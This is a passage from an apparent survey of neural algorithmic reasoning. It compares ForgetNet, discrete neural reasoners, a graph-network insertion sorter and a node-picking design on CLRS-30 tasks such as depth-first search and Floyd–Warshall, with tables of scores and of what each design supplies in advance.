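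Mahdavi and colleagues found a further difficulty in how CLRS-30 numbers the nodes. Depth-first search always continues to the unvisited neighbour with the lowest index, and the benchmark spaces the indices evenly between 0 and 1. A network that was perfect on 16-node graphs failed on graphs made from the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, whose indices lie between 0 and 0.25. Both sets of graphs were the same size, so a longer search did not cause the failure.

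### Networks without memory

The strongest evidence against a general obstacle to learning depth-first search comes from ForgetNet, a network that passes only its predicted hints from one step to the next. The usual processor also receives the previous step's node vectors, which can carry any information between steps, including a half-finished answer from some other algorithm. ForgetNet discards these vectors after each step. Bohde and colleagues argue that they are unnecessary because each CLRS-30 hint contains the complete state of the algorithm and so determines the next state.

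ForgetNet beat the same network with memory on 23 of the 30 algorithms. G-ForgetNet, a variant, keeps the memory but multiplies it by a learned gate between 0 and 1, with a penalty for leaving the gate open. The table gives scores in percent on inputs of 64 nodes, averaged over ten runs.

| Algorithm | With memory | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.3 | 97.1 | 74.3 |
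| Insertion sort | 70.6 | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| Bellman–Ford | 97.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 53.0 | 38.1 | 56.3 |

On Floyd–Warshall, ForgetNet did worse because it was harder to train. Early in training, its first predicted hint is inaccurate, the second step starts from that hint, and the errors build up. Memory gives the training signal another route through the steps. G-ForgetNet has a gate that provides this route at first and then closes almost completely. G-ForgetNet beat the network with memory on all 30 algorithms.

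The result on depth-first search weakens the hypothesis about NC, at least for networks trained with hints. A single step of depth-first search is simple even if the whole search is long, and ForgetNet only has to learn single steps. The hypothesis could still hold for networks trained on final answers alone. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's improved network, trained this way, scored 35% on depth-first search.

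A high score doesn't prove that ForgetNet follows the taught steps, because the processor still receives the original input at every step. In sorting, it could ignore the hints and compare all the items in the last step, so ForgetNet could have scored 95.2% on insertion sort by using the one-layer method. Depth-first search has no comparably simple one-layer solution, so ForgetNet's 97.1% on that task is better evidence that the network uses its chain of hints.

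### A finite set of states

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) restricts the network much further. After each step, every node and edge must be in one of a few predefined states, such as "visited" or "not visited". Each node accepts a message from exactly one neighbour. Numbers such as distances stay outside the node vectors. They can influence which neighbour a node selects, but the network can apply only fixed operations to them: keeping a number, adding 1 to it, or passing it along an edge to be added to others.

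The new networks were restricted to predefined states and trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes, with the correct state supplied at every step. They scored 100% on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes on all six tasks, including breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm and Prim's algorithm. On shortest paths with 1,600 nodes, the baseline PGN got 84.5% of the predecessors right but solved no graph completely. Without the restriction to predefined states, the new networks did no better than baselines like PGN.

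This design also allows a much stronger check than any test score. A node's next state depends only on its current state and one message, which have finitely many combinations, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could confirm that every possible transition in their trained networks was correct. They also checked that the numbers are used only to break ties between neighbours whose states have equal priority. The two checks guarantee that the network follows the algorithm on a graph of any size, provided that it runs for the right number of steps, which the experimenters supply.

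Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the idea to insertion sort. Their network arranges the list as a chain in which each item exchanges messages only with its neighbours, so no item can be compared with all the others at once. Each node has one of six states marking its role, such as the item now moving left or the item it is being compared with. The network receives the result of every comparison between neighbours and learns when to swap their values and how to update the states. It makes one comparison per step, with at most 120 comparisons for a list of 16 numbers and 8,128 for a list of 128. After training on lists of 16, it sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers correctly.

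The network needed one additional training target. When a number reaches its place, the next number in the list must become active, but it may be too far away to receive that information from its neighbours. An extra node therefore gathers information from the whole chain and sends it to every item. During training, this node is also trained to predict whether the current number has finished moving. Without that target, gradient descent did not find the algorithm, and the network sorted none of the lists, even at length 16. It still had the chain, the predefined states, and correct states and values to learn from at every step, and the extra node still received all the information it needed.

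*Tackling GNARLy Problems* (Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) uses the network only to pick a node, or two nodes in turn if the algorithm works on edges. Ordinary code then performs the algorithm's update. This prevents invalid steps, but the network can still choose badly. It can learn its choices from an existing algorithm or, if there is none, from a reward for good solutions.

The four designs differ in how much of the algorithm they supply in advance.

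| Design | What passes from step to step | Knowledge supplied |
|---|---|---|
| ForgetNet | predicted hints | hints that contain the algorithm's complete state |
| Discrete reasoner of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova | predefined states and separate numbers | the states, their correct sequence, operations on numbers and the number of steps |
| Insertion sorter of Mylonas and Spyropoulos | six node states and the list's values | the states and their correct sequence, the chain, the results of comparisons and a signal for the end of each insertion |
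| Node picker of Schutz and colleagues | the algorithm's own variables | the update rule and which choices it permits |

Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues go further by using a training set that spells out every instruction. For breadth-first search, this includes instructions for managing each node's place in a queue.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried to train their discrete network without hints, but only on breadth-first search. This algorithm needs just two node states and two edge states, but no trained network solved all the validation graphs. The best networks had more states than the algorithm needs and used them to label nodes by their distance from the source. A network with k node states could label distances up to about k, and most of its correct answers were for nodes within that range. The method failed at distances greater than those in the training data.
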